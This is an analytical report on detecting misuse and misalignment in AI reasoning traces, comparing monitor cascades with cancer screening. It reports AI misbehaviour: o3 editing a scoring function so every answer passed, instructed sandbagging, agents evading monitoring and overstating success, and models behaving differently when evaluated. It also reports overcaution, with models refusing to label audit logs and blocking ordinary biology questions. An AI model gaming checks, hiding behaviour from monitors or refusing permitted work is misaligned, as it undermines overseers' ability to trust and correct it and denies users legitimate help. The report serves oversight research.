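A second test takes time, and the developer has to decide whether the model keeps writing in the meantime. OpenAI's probes for GPT-6 Astra pause the text before it reaches the user. *FreoStream* instead lets generation continue while a verifier assesses where the text is heading.

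Suppose the second test takes two seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second. If the system pauses generation during the test, each of the 2% of harmless traces that trigger a first alarm is delayed by two seconds. If generation continues, there is no delay, but a harmful trace continues for another 100 tokens, or about four sentences. This may do no damage in a trace that only the developer can read. In an answer, four sentences could include the critical step of a recipe, and an agent could delete a database in less than two seconds.

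Letting the model continue also helps because the extra text may show what the model intended. In the earlier example, where harmful and harmless traces described an attack in much the same words, waiting from sentence 40 to sentence 60 raised precision from about 1% to 31%. A verifier that runs alongside the model can use those 20 sentences if the developer is willing to let the harmful traces continue too.

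A compromise for agents is to let the model keep reasoning but hold back its next action until the second test finishes. A false alarm then delays the agent only if it is ready to act before the second test is done.

Repeated checks can also reduce the benefit of confirmation. After the second test clears a trace, the model continues and may set off the first test again. If a harmless trace triggers the first test ten times, and the second test has an independent 2% chance of confirming each alarm, the trace has an 18% chance of a confirmed false alarm. The chance is lower if the second test tends to give the same result on similar text.

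The safest way to account for shared errors and repeated alarms is to calibrate both tests together. A developer can run the whole cascade in shadow mode and count the harmless traces that end with a confirmed alarm. Measuring each test separately and multiplying their false alarm rates would miss these effects.

### Cases the first test never passes on

The running example's cascade misses 14 or 15 misuse traces. Ten of them never reach the second test, so even a perfect second test could not raise the detection rate above 90%.

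Screening for bowel cancer has the same limit. People who test positive on a cheap stool test for hidden blood then have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Multitarget Stool DNA Testing for Colorectal-Cancer Screening*, Imperiale, Ransohoff and colleagues (2014) gave all 9,989 participants a colonoscopy, whatever their stool results, to measure what stool tests miss. They compared the standard test for hidden blood with one that also looks for altered DNA. The numbers of colonoscopies below are rounded estimates from the published rates.

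| Stool test | Colonoscopies after a positive result | Cancers found, of 65 | Cancers missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blood test | 700 | 48 | 17 |
| DNA and blood test | 1,600 | 60 | 5 |

Staged screening with the blood test avoids about 9,300 colonoscopies but misses 17 cancers. The more sensitive test finds 12 more cancers but requires about 900 more colonoscopies. Many of the other positive results were still useful because they came from growths that might have become cancer.

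A developer who lowers the first threshold faces a similar choice. Suppose the first test now catches 97 of the 100 misuse traces but also flags 10% of harmless ones. If the second test still keeps 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones, the cascade catches 92 cases of misuse, up from 86, but false alarms rise from 396 to about 2,000. The increase might be smaller in practice, since the added traces look less suspicious and the second test should clear a larger share of them. To hold false alarms at about 400, the second test would have to keep only 0.4% of the first test's false alarms.

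Outside a study, nobody gives a second test to every case, so a developer needs another way to find out what the first test misses. OpenAI does this by sampling traffic that the first layer of its internal monitoring did not flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes that system, which monitors for agents acting without authorisation, as a series of layers:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes.
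- **Layer 1:** a model-based reviewer.
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent.
- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation.
- **Human response:** staff who can intervene before an incident grows.

Each added layer can remove false alarms but can also discard true ones. If the probes caught 90% of incidents and each of the three automated layers above them kept 95% of those it received, about 77% of incidents would reach a person. These rates are invented, and the real losses could be much smaller if the later layers mainly gather evidence.

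Sampling unflagged traces helps the developer estimate how much misuse the first test misses, but it is an inefficient way to catch that misuse. In the running example, about 980,000 traces raise no first alarm, and ten of them are misuse. If the developer sends a random tenth of the unflagged traces to the second test, that test will receive about 98,000 traces, including one case of misuse on average. Even if the second test wrongly flags only 0.1% of these less suspicious traces, it will raise about 98 false alarms for that one case.

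The developer can improve its chances of finding missed cases by sampling more heavily just below the first threshold, where they are more likely, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It still needs to sample some low scores at random, because a new kind of misuse might not raise the first test's score at all. OpenAI also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests can include many harmful cases, so they measure detection more precisely than a random sample does, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already seen or imagined.

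### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has added another layer that runs after each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system appends to the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

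Since the model has already processed the conversation, this takes much less computation than having another model read it from the beginning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. The assessment also covers the whole response, so it avoids the false alarms that arise when a classifier reads only half of a harmless passage.

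Zhang and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those marked as high priority. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not detection of confirmed misuse. The false positive rate is presumably also measured against that classifier's judgements.

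The difference can be large when misuse is rare. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 590 traces in the running example, of which 90 are misuse and 500 are false alarms. At 78% agreement, self-assessment would also flag 460 of these. If it agreed equally often on true and false alarms, it would catch about 70 of the 90 cases of misuse. But it could also reach 78% by flagging 460 of the false alarms and none of the misuse. That extreme is implausible, and the higher agreement on high-priority cases is evidence against it, but the 78% alone does not rule it out.

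Agreement with the stronger classifier can also understate how useful the method is. If self-assessment flags real misuse that the stronger classifier missed, the flag counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so it was probably right in at least some of the cases where the two disagreed.

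Training may have increased the agreement. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also supplied the reference flags, the 78% partly measures how well Fable 5 learned to imitate it, including its mistakes. Self-assessment may also share errors with the original response. If a user's false story convinces Claude to answer a harmful question, it may also convince Claude that the conversation was harmless.

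A 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in the running example, too many to act on individually. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses the assessments offline instead of blocking responses with them. Each night, the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with many high-priority flags to the safety team. According to the same report, working offline also helps because attackers who see a response blocked can reword the request until it gets through.

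Grouping flags by organisation is a kind of second test. An organisation with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would average ten flags at a 1% false positive rate. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more flags in a day would be less than one in a million, so a cluster of that size would be strong evidence that something was different about the account. But the organisation might just do security research, and its harmless conversations could each have a 5% chance of being flagged. It would then average 50 flags a day and reach the safety team almost every night. Grouping also delays action until after the harm may have occurred, and it can miss a user who makes one dangerous request and never returns.

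## Flagged thoughts that would never have led to harm

A classifier may correctly flag a harmful plan that the model drafted but would have dropped anyway. A second test can clear alarms that were wrong about what the trace contained, but not this kind, because an accurate reviewer will confirm that the plan is there. This is overdiagnosis, which in medicine means correctly finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient.

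### Right about the plan, wrong about the danger

| | False alarm | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A mammogram shows a shadow, and the biopsy finds no cancer. | The biopsy finds a real cancer, but it grows so slowly that the woman would have died of something else before noticing it. |
| An agent asked to free disk space | The agent writes, "An intruder would delete the backups first," and moves them somewhere safer. | The agent writes commands to delete another team's backups, then decides unprompted that they aren't its to delete and asks for more storage. |

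An alarm on the last trace is false if the classifier is meant to detect harmful actions, but correct if it is meant to detect harmful plans. A developer who wants a warning before harm occurs has to look for plans, some of which will not lead to harm.

Spotting plans more accurately doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the 100 harmful traces in the running example all contain an explicit plan, and the model drafts and abandons a similar plan in 2,000 other traces. An older classifier catches 60% of plans, while a better one catches 95% and makes far fewer mistakes on traces that contain no plan.

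| | Older classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged plans that the model would carry out | 60 | 95 |
| Flagged plans that the model would abandon | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Flagged traces with no plan | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right about the plan | 56% | 95% |
| Share of alarms on traces that would end in harm | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The better classifier catches 35 more harmful traces and raises fewer alarms overall, but it also overdiagnoses 700 more traces. If the extra plans it finds are faint ones that models nearly always drop, the ratio of extra harmful traces caught to extra overdiagnoses is lower than 35 to 700.

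### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound for an extra $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch report in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014) that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate from the disease stayed stable.

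According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, nearly all the patients had treatment, even though nearly all the tumours were of a type that seldom causes symptoms. About two thirds had radical surgery and needed replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 people who had surgery, 11% developed underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

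A rise in detected cancers without a fall in deaths is the characteristic sign of overdiagnosis, because deaths should fall if screening finds dangerous cancers early enough for treatment to help. A real increase in the disease, offset by better treatment, could produce the same pattern. The American Thyroid Association points out that cancers found without screening also rose, by 18.7%, so part of the increase may have been real.

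Later data make it unlikely that a real increase in thyroid cancer explains most of the rise in diagnoses. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that diagnoses fell from 115 per 100,000 adults in 2012 to 64 in 2015, while deaths stayed between about 300 and 400 a year from 2006 to 2015. Three years is a short time to see the effect of missing a slow cancer, but the paper's comparison by income supports the same conclusion. The richest fifth of adults were about twice as likely as the poorest fifth to have been screened. In 2012 their diagnosis rate was 75% higher, yet their death rate was lower. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had lower rates of both diagnosis and death.

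*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates a decline in the death rate to the early 2000s, so the data don't rule out some benefit from early detection.

*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) covers only people diagnosed with thyroid cancer. Among those diagnosed in 2005, the disease killed 1.94 per 1,000 patients per year. The rate fell to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, near the peak of detection, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. At first sight, detection seems to have saved lives, and more people seem to have died because it was cut back.

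But adding patients who were never in danger also lowers the death rate among patients. If 10 of 1,000 patients die, the rate is 1%. If doctors then diagnose another 9,000 people with harmless tumours, the same 10 people die but the rate drops to 0.1%. Kim and colleagues think that doctors may now be overlooking some high-risk patients, but they can't confirm or exclude this with their data. Patients diagnosed in 2018 were also followed for less than two years on average, and advanced cancers probably cause a large share of the deaths in that period.

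A developer could make the same mistake with traces. If the share of flagged traces that end in harm falls from 10% to 5% after a new classifier comes into use, the alarms may be preventing harm, or the classifier may just be flagging more plans that the model would have abandoned.

### Neuroblastoma in Quebec and Germany

Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, is a closer parallel to an abandoned plan because it sometimes disappears without treatment (Testing Treatments, *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*). A urine test can detect it before symptoms appear. Two large studies compared screened and unscreened children, which gives stronger evidence than a national trend.

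*Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods, Gao and colleagues, 2002) followed children born in Quebec between 1989 and 1994, whose parents could have them tested for the cancer at three weeks and six months. Over nine years, deaths from neuroblastoma were no lower than in unscreened North American groups or in Quebec before screening. Van Hoff's *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?* summarises an earlier report on the same project, which found about twice as many cases in Quebec as in Ontario and Minnesota. Almost all the extra cases were at an early stage, and the number of advanced cases was similar in all three places.

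*Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) describes a study that offered screening to about 2.6 million children in six German states. Parents of almost 1.5 million accepted. The controls were 2.1 million children in the other ten states.

| | Screened children | Control area |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stage 4 (widespread) cancer per 100,000 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

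Screening found 149 cancers, and 3 of those children (2%) died. Another 55 children tested negative and later developed the disease, and 14 of them (25%) died. The screened group as a whole did no better than the controls, so the lower death rate among the detected cases was not evidence that early detection saved lives. The test had mostly found the cancers least likely to kill and missed many of the fatal ones.

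Schilling and colleagues estimate that screening overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000 (95% interval 4.6 to 9.2). That is about 100 of the 149 children whose cancers were detected. A clinical summary from the insurer Cigna gives the German test's precision as 8.4%, which implies roughly 1,600 false alarms. A test that flagged only real cancers would have eliminated those false alarms but still overdiagnosed about 100 children.

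Overdiagnosis can be a larger problem than false positives. A Canadian analysis covered by HealthDay (2005) estimated that the United States and Canada spared more than 9,200 children unnecessary treatment and more than 5,000 a false positive result by not adopting neuroblastoma screening.

### Why estimates for breast cancer disagree

Estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis range from 0% to 54%. Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, attribute the range partly to differing definitions. If 15 of 100 cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed, and women find another 50 cancers themselves, the overdiagnosis rate is 15% among screen-detected cancers but 10% among all cancers. Researchers also lack a good comparison group once most women have access to screening.

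Estimates of overdiagnosis also depend heavily on the method. One method counts how many more cancers are diagnosed in a screened population than in an unscreened one, which can exaggerate overdiagnosis because screening brings diagnoses forward. Suppose that 100 women a year would develop symptoms, and a new programme finds every cancer two years early. Doctors would diagnose about 300 cancers in its first year, even though none of them is overdiagnosed. Researchers would need a long follow-up to see that the extra 200 would have caused symptoms anyway.

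Ryser and colleagues used the other approach, modeling how cancers develop and how likely each woman is to die of something else first. They fitted their model to records of 35,986 women, who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 cancer diagnoses. For women screened every two years from age 50 to 74, they estimated that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed (95% interval 9.4% to 26.5%). Earlier estimates were 30% from a Canadian trial that counted extra cancers and 1% to 12% from other models.

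This kind of model depends on assumptions about how tumours develop, which nobody can watch. When Ryser and colleagues assumed that every cancer would eventually progress, their estimate fell from 15.4% to 10.9%.

The study also separated two sources of overdiagnosis. Cancers that would never have progressed made up 6.1% of screen-detected cases. In another 9.3%, the cancer was progressing, but the woman would have died of another cause before symptoms appeared. A plan in a reasoning trace can likewise lead to no harm because the model abandons it, or because the user closes the session or the system denies the agent permission. Counting these outcomes separately would be sensible, since a model stopped only by a missing permission might succeed next time.

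Having mammograms every year instead of every two years barely changed the estimated rate of overdiagnosis for breast cancer, which was 14.6% with annual tests. The average progressive tumour was detectable for 6.6 years before it caused symptoms, so even a test every two years had several chances to find it. A plan that a model abandons while reasoning may last only three sentences. A classifier that checks every sentence would catch many of these plans, while one that checks every 20 sentences would miss them. Frequent checks could therefore increase overdiagnosis much more for reasoning traces than for breast cancer.

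### Letting flagged traces finish

Doctors can rarely find out how a particular tumour would have developed if left alone, because most patients choose treatment. About 93% of the Korean patients in Kang and colleagues' data had surgery. A developer can find out much more easily whether a flagged trace would have led to harm, by letting it continue.

In shadow mode this happens automatically. For traces too dangerous to continue on a live service, the developer can copy the agent's state at the moment of the alarm into a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation files and accounts, and let the agent continue there. Reviewers then judge the outcome without knowing what the classifier flagged. With the better classifier in the example, 95 of 1,995 flagged plans, or 4.8%, would end in harm. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten harmful outcomes, enough to estimate the true share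 at between roughly 2% and 9%.

The developer can also continue the same trace many times from the same point, whereas a doctor can observe only one outcome for each patient. If 3 of 100 continuations end in harm, the plan had about a 3% risk of harm, even if the original trace ended harmlessly.

A limited search of research papers found no study that let flagged traces finish, either on live traffic or in shadow mode, and counted how many ended in harm. Developers may have made such counts internally or published them elsewhere.

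The closest evidence comes from studies that gave models harmful requests and labelled the thoughts and answers separately. *SafeChain* (2025) reports results for two sets of requests, and *Think in Safety* (2025) tests models that can reason about images. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a comparable table for OpenThinker-7B, a small open model. The last column is calculated from the papers' figures.

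| Test | Unsafe thought, safe answer | Unsafe thought, unsafe answer | Share of unsafe thoughts with a safe answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *SafeChain*, StrongReject requests | 22.4% | 34.8% | 39% |
| *SafeChain*, WildJailbreak requests | 8.1% | 36.5% | 18% |
| *Think in Safety*, R1-Onevision | 14.2% | 42.8% | 25% |
| *Think in Safety*, QVQ-Preview | 4.4% | 24.2% | 15% |
| *Think in Safety*, Kimi-VL-Thinking | 4.6% | 48.2% | 9% |
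| *Trade-offs*, OpenThinker-7B | 12.5% | 86.6% | 13% |

In these tests, between 9% and 39% of unsafe thoughts came before a safe answer. The share would probably be far higher on a live service, because most users ask for nothing harmful and current commercial models refuse more reliably than the tested models did. The term "unsafe thought" also covers more than drafted plans.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, came closer to the experiment that a developer would need. They took four open models, cut each reasoning trace after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. If $q$ is the share of those responses that refuse, they measured disagreement as the average of

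$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. This is about what would result if 19 in 20 responses from every shortened trace agreed.

They also looked for points where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 responses before and after each switch. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a switch. About three quarters of switches came when at least 95% of the sampled responses already agreed on whether to comply, and most had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. A model that appears to decide against a harmful plan as it reasons may therefore never have been likely to carry it out.

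That would make overdiagnosis common but partly predictable, since the outcome may already be settled when the classifier raises an alarm. However, Ri and colleagues studied whether models comply with or refuse a request, which is a simpler decision than whether an agent carries out a plan over many steps. They also chose their cut-off points by length and changes in the text rather than by when a classifier raised an alarm. The answers that Chan and colleagues generated from shortened traces show what a model would do if it stopped thinking at that point, which may differ from what it would do after more thinking.

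Sandbox results can also be misleading. Korbak and colleagues warn that models sometimes recognise they are being evaluated and may then behave differently. A model that notices the imitation files could abandon a plan it would have carried out with real ones.

### Where traces differ from tumours

Attackers, unlike tumours in cancer screening, can respond to a published screening policy. If they learn that a developer ignores plans that the model later rejects, they can ask the model to write a detailed plan and then reject it. The share of flagged plans that led to no harm in last month's shadow test might then poorly predict the share in next month's traffic.

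Screening studies also need many deaths before they can show that detection isn't reducing them. South Korea had more than 300 deaths from thyroid cancer every year, but the worst harms from AI may be too rare to count this way. If a developer let 10,000 flagged plans finish and none ended in harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a service that produced 2,000 such plans a day could have a harmful outcome about every two days. This might be acceptable if the harm were deleted test files, but it would be intolerable for help with a nerve agent, where a single missed case could kill thousands.

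Unlike a harmless tumour, which concerns only one patient, an abandoned plan can reveal a tendency that is present in every conversation, because the same trained model runs in all of them. If the model drafts a plan to copy confidential files in one trace and then drops it, the next user's instructions may make it more likely to carry out such a plan.

Even when a model's plan leads to no harm, it may reveal that the user is dangerous. In an example from *Chain of Risk*, someone asks how to cook poison into food to kill a person. The model considers doses and ways to hide the taste, then refuses and suggests contacting a crisis line.

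Overdiagnosis matters less for AI than for medicine in one respect, because a developer can often restart an interrupted trace, while a surgeon can't put a thyroid back. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful when having the model try again takes few resources. This advantage is smaller if the alarm leads to a banned account.

### Recording abandoned plans without acting on them

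Doctors have responded to overdiagnosis by testing and treating small findings less. US radiology guidelines cited by The ASCO Post recommend no further tests for most thyroid nodules under 1.5 centimetres found during scans for something else. Some hospitals offer regular scans instead of surgery for small thyroid cancers.

A developer could treat drafted plans similarly. The classifier would record the passage but stop the model only if it tried to act on the plan. The user would lose nothing if the model changed course, and the developer would still have the evidence.

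These records would be most useful in bulk. Suppose one version of a model drafts and abandons 2,000 harmful plans per million traces and the next version drafts 3,000. If the traces are independent and the traffic is similar, the count would rarely vary by more than about 130 by chance, so the increase would be worth investigating even if neither version had caused harm. The developer could find out which kinds of tasks lead to these plans and test the model on harder versions of those tasks.

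Recording a flagged passage isn't enough if the passage itself is dangerous and the user can read the trace. A developer may also prefer to interrupt at the first sign of the most severe harms, even though most of those interruptions will be unnecessary.

The records could also tempt a developer to train the model not to write such plans. Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the reasoning can make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. The number of recorded plans might then fall because the model had stopped writing them down. The developer could check for this by comparing the number of recorded plans with the number of harmful actions in sandbox tests. It would be a warning sign if recorded plans fell but harmful actions did not.

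## What false alarms cost users, reviewers and developers

Much of the public evidence on how false alarms affect users comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, and from OpenAI's coding tools. The classifiers in these products check requests, answers and files, so applying this evidence to reasoning traces is an inference.

### Biologists and the Fable 5 safeguards

On average, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fall back to a weaker model, but the share was far higher in biology because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost the whole subject at launch. The company acknowledged in its launch statement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Silicon Canals describes press tests in which the question "What are mitochondria" went to the weaker model, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms.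 Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that a coding session could fall back on its first turn, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

The average rate can be low even when the rate for one profession is very high. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve laboratory biology, and that 90% of those fall back to the weaker model, compared with 2% of other sessions. The average is then 3.8%, but a laboratory biology session is 45 times as likely to fall back as any other session.

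Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and announced the result on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and produced new training data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and students asking about cells benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

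Professionals gained less partly because of how Anthropic defines a false positive. A flag counts as false only when the content is outside the scope of the classifier's rules, and those rules cover research that could help develop either a cure or a weapon. Flagging a virologist's vaccine research therefore counts as a correct detection, even though no misuse is taking place. Anthropic could eliminate every false positive under this definition and still block that virologist.

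A single fallback can also affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back, and the same request may then trigger the classifier again. A file, a search result or a stored memory can trigger it, so the user may not know what to change. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, but not for those its cybersecurity classifier blocks at that point. It says the categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates, which implies a higher rate for cybersecurity.

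### Security researchers and OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI added cybersecurity safeguards to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "High" threshold for hacking ability, though it had no definitive evidence of this (*GPT-5.3-Codex*). Its classifiers sent suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. On 12 February 2026 a paying user noticed that the service had slowed, turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user posted the log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

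OpenAI planned to notify rerouted users and direct them to an identity verification form, according to a company statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By April the product displayed a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan also found dozens of false positives that developers had reported on GitHub. These reports show that false positives occurred but not how often, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the classifier checked.

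For some GPT-5.6 models, a flagged request triggers an extra check that can delay the answer, and the user can retry with a faster, less capable model. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the extra check can temporarily apply to all its requests, including those unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI says that a notice about the check does not by itself mean that the user broke its rules. Users can report a mistaken check, but feedback on a response doesn't immediately remove checks from the account.

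One person's false alarms may also affect other people. In its developer documentation, OpenAI warns that it may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to its cybersecurity models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the organisation attaches an identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible for the activity, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation could lose access because of false alarms about one penetration tester's legitimate work.

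False alarms also obstruct people who test AI models on the public's behalf. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one set of tasks, ProgramBench.

### Effects that outlast the alarm

Cancer screening offers some evidence on how a false alarm affects people after it is cleared up. Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, followed 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms, along with women screened on the same day who had normal results. Six months after the final diagnosis, women with false positives reported changes in inner calmness and in their values as great as those of women who had cancer. After three years, they still did worse than women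 with normal results on all 12 measures, although the difference was statistically significant on only four.

A chatbot refusing or rerouting a question is trivial compared with a suspected cancer, so it would not have these effects. An account ban may be a closer parallel because it can threaten someone's income or reputation.

Studies differ on whether women return for screening after a false positive. In a 2007 review by Brewer, Salz and Lillie, American women with false positives were slightly more likely to return than those with normal results, Canadian women were less likely, and European women were about as likely. In a larger American study by Miglioretti and colleagues in 2024, 77% of women returned after a normal result. The adjusted figure was about 2 percentage points lower if a false alarm had led only to more images, 10 points lower if it had led to a biopsy recommendation,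 and 16 points lower if doctors had asked for another check within months.

The women differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that what follows the alarm matters more than the alarm itself. By analogy, users might readily forgive a two-second pause while a second test clears their request, but be more likely to leave a service that keeps them under extra checks for weeks.

### How many hours reviewers need

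Suppose the service in the running example handles its 1,000,000 traces every day, and each reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm and can review alarms for six hours a day.

| Classifier | Alarms per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed | Hours per real case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 independent checks, 0.01% false alarm rate each | 19,890 | 3,315 | 553 | 37 |
| One decision per trace, 1% false alarm rate | 10,089 | 1,682 | 280 | 19 |
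| One decision per trace, 0.05% false alarm rate | 590 | 98 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 200 checks, then a second test | 482 | 80 | 13 | 0.9 |

Ten minutes is a low estimate for reviewing a flagged trace. A trace of 200 sentences has roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so to finish in that time a reviewer would have to start near the flagged passage and skip much of the rest. Agents write far more, and a transcript of a million tokens would take about 50 hours to read.

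Investigators therefore hand much of the reading to other models. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made errors that its staff had not caught.

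Developers can reduce both computation and false alarms by auditing only selected actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a language model that labels an agent's actions as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the trace. With no rules limiting when it was called, the auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe traces, flagged 11.8% of safe ones and used about 48,000 tokens per run. With tuned rules for when to call it, the auditor used about 15,000 tokens and flagged 5.9% of safe traces, but it caught only 72.8% of unsafe ones. With the same rules before tuning, it caught 37.0% of unsafe traces and raised more false alarms than it did without rules.

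### Where 3,000 false alarms for 2,000 catches came from

A heading in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. The article covers the pilot study that Hall and Thompson published as a post on 15 October 2026.

They used METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, including 1,014 benign ones. The misbehaviour is mainly reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 edited a scoring function so that every answer passed. METR found no natural sandbagging, so it instructed a model to sabotage tasks and then had another model delete mentions of the instruction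 from the reasoning.

Hall and Thompson had five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, audit the transcripts. They also tested the models on a second dataset of risky agent behaviour in real use. They tried to include Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. At a fixed 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

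Raising 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches means a precision of 40%. With a 5% false alarm rate and a detection rate between 80% and 98%, that implies a base rate of 3% to 4%, which is high but not absurd for coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and overstating their success in about another 2%. For a single behaviour at a 2% base rate, the same auditors would raise 5,000 to 6,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches. For misuse at the running example's base rate of 0.01%, they would raise at least a million.

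The study also included too few benign transcripts to show how the auditors would perform at a much stricter threshold. A 5% false alarm rate on the 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts means about 51 false alarms, which is enough to estimate a rate. A 0.05% rate would mean about half a false alarm on average, which is not. METR concluded that such monitors are useful if people have time to review some false positives, but that much room for improvement remains where only a very small number is acceptable.

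Hall and Thompson consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but don't think it is feasible to catch nearly every case with them. The estimates still fail when the behaviour is much rarer than the false alarms.

### Reviewers who miss rare cases

Reviewers may also get worse at their work when most alarms are false. According to a blog post by Voss, 85% to 99% of clinical monitor alarms are false or need no action, and some nurses stop responding to them. Alarms in the running example are false about as often. Unlike nurses, though, trace reviewers whose only job is to read alarms cannot simply ignore them.

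Such a reviewer can still overlook real cases. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of traces behaved the same way, they would recognise about 84 of the running example's 90 true alarms when real cases were common, but only 63 when they were rare. False alarms would then waste reviewers' time and also reduce the amount of misuse they catch. No study cited here has tested this on reasoning traces.

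Fleck and Mitroff challenged the result in 2007, arguing that people had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and pressed the key before they could stop themselves. When they let people correct their last answer, the extra misses almost disappeared. But in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people searching images of luggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists by adding known cancers to a clinic's ordinary mammograms. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, but only 12% in a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers. The effect therefore seems real for difficult searches, and an undo button is unlikely to remove it.

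A developer could make misuse less rare in the review queue by planting known examples among the alarms. This would also show how often reviewers miss misuse. It works best when precision is already fairly good. Raising the share of misuse to 10% in the queue of 19,890 alarms would take about 2,100 planted examples and add 350 hours of review. The queue of 590 alarms would need none to reach 10%, because 15% of its alarms are already real.

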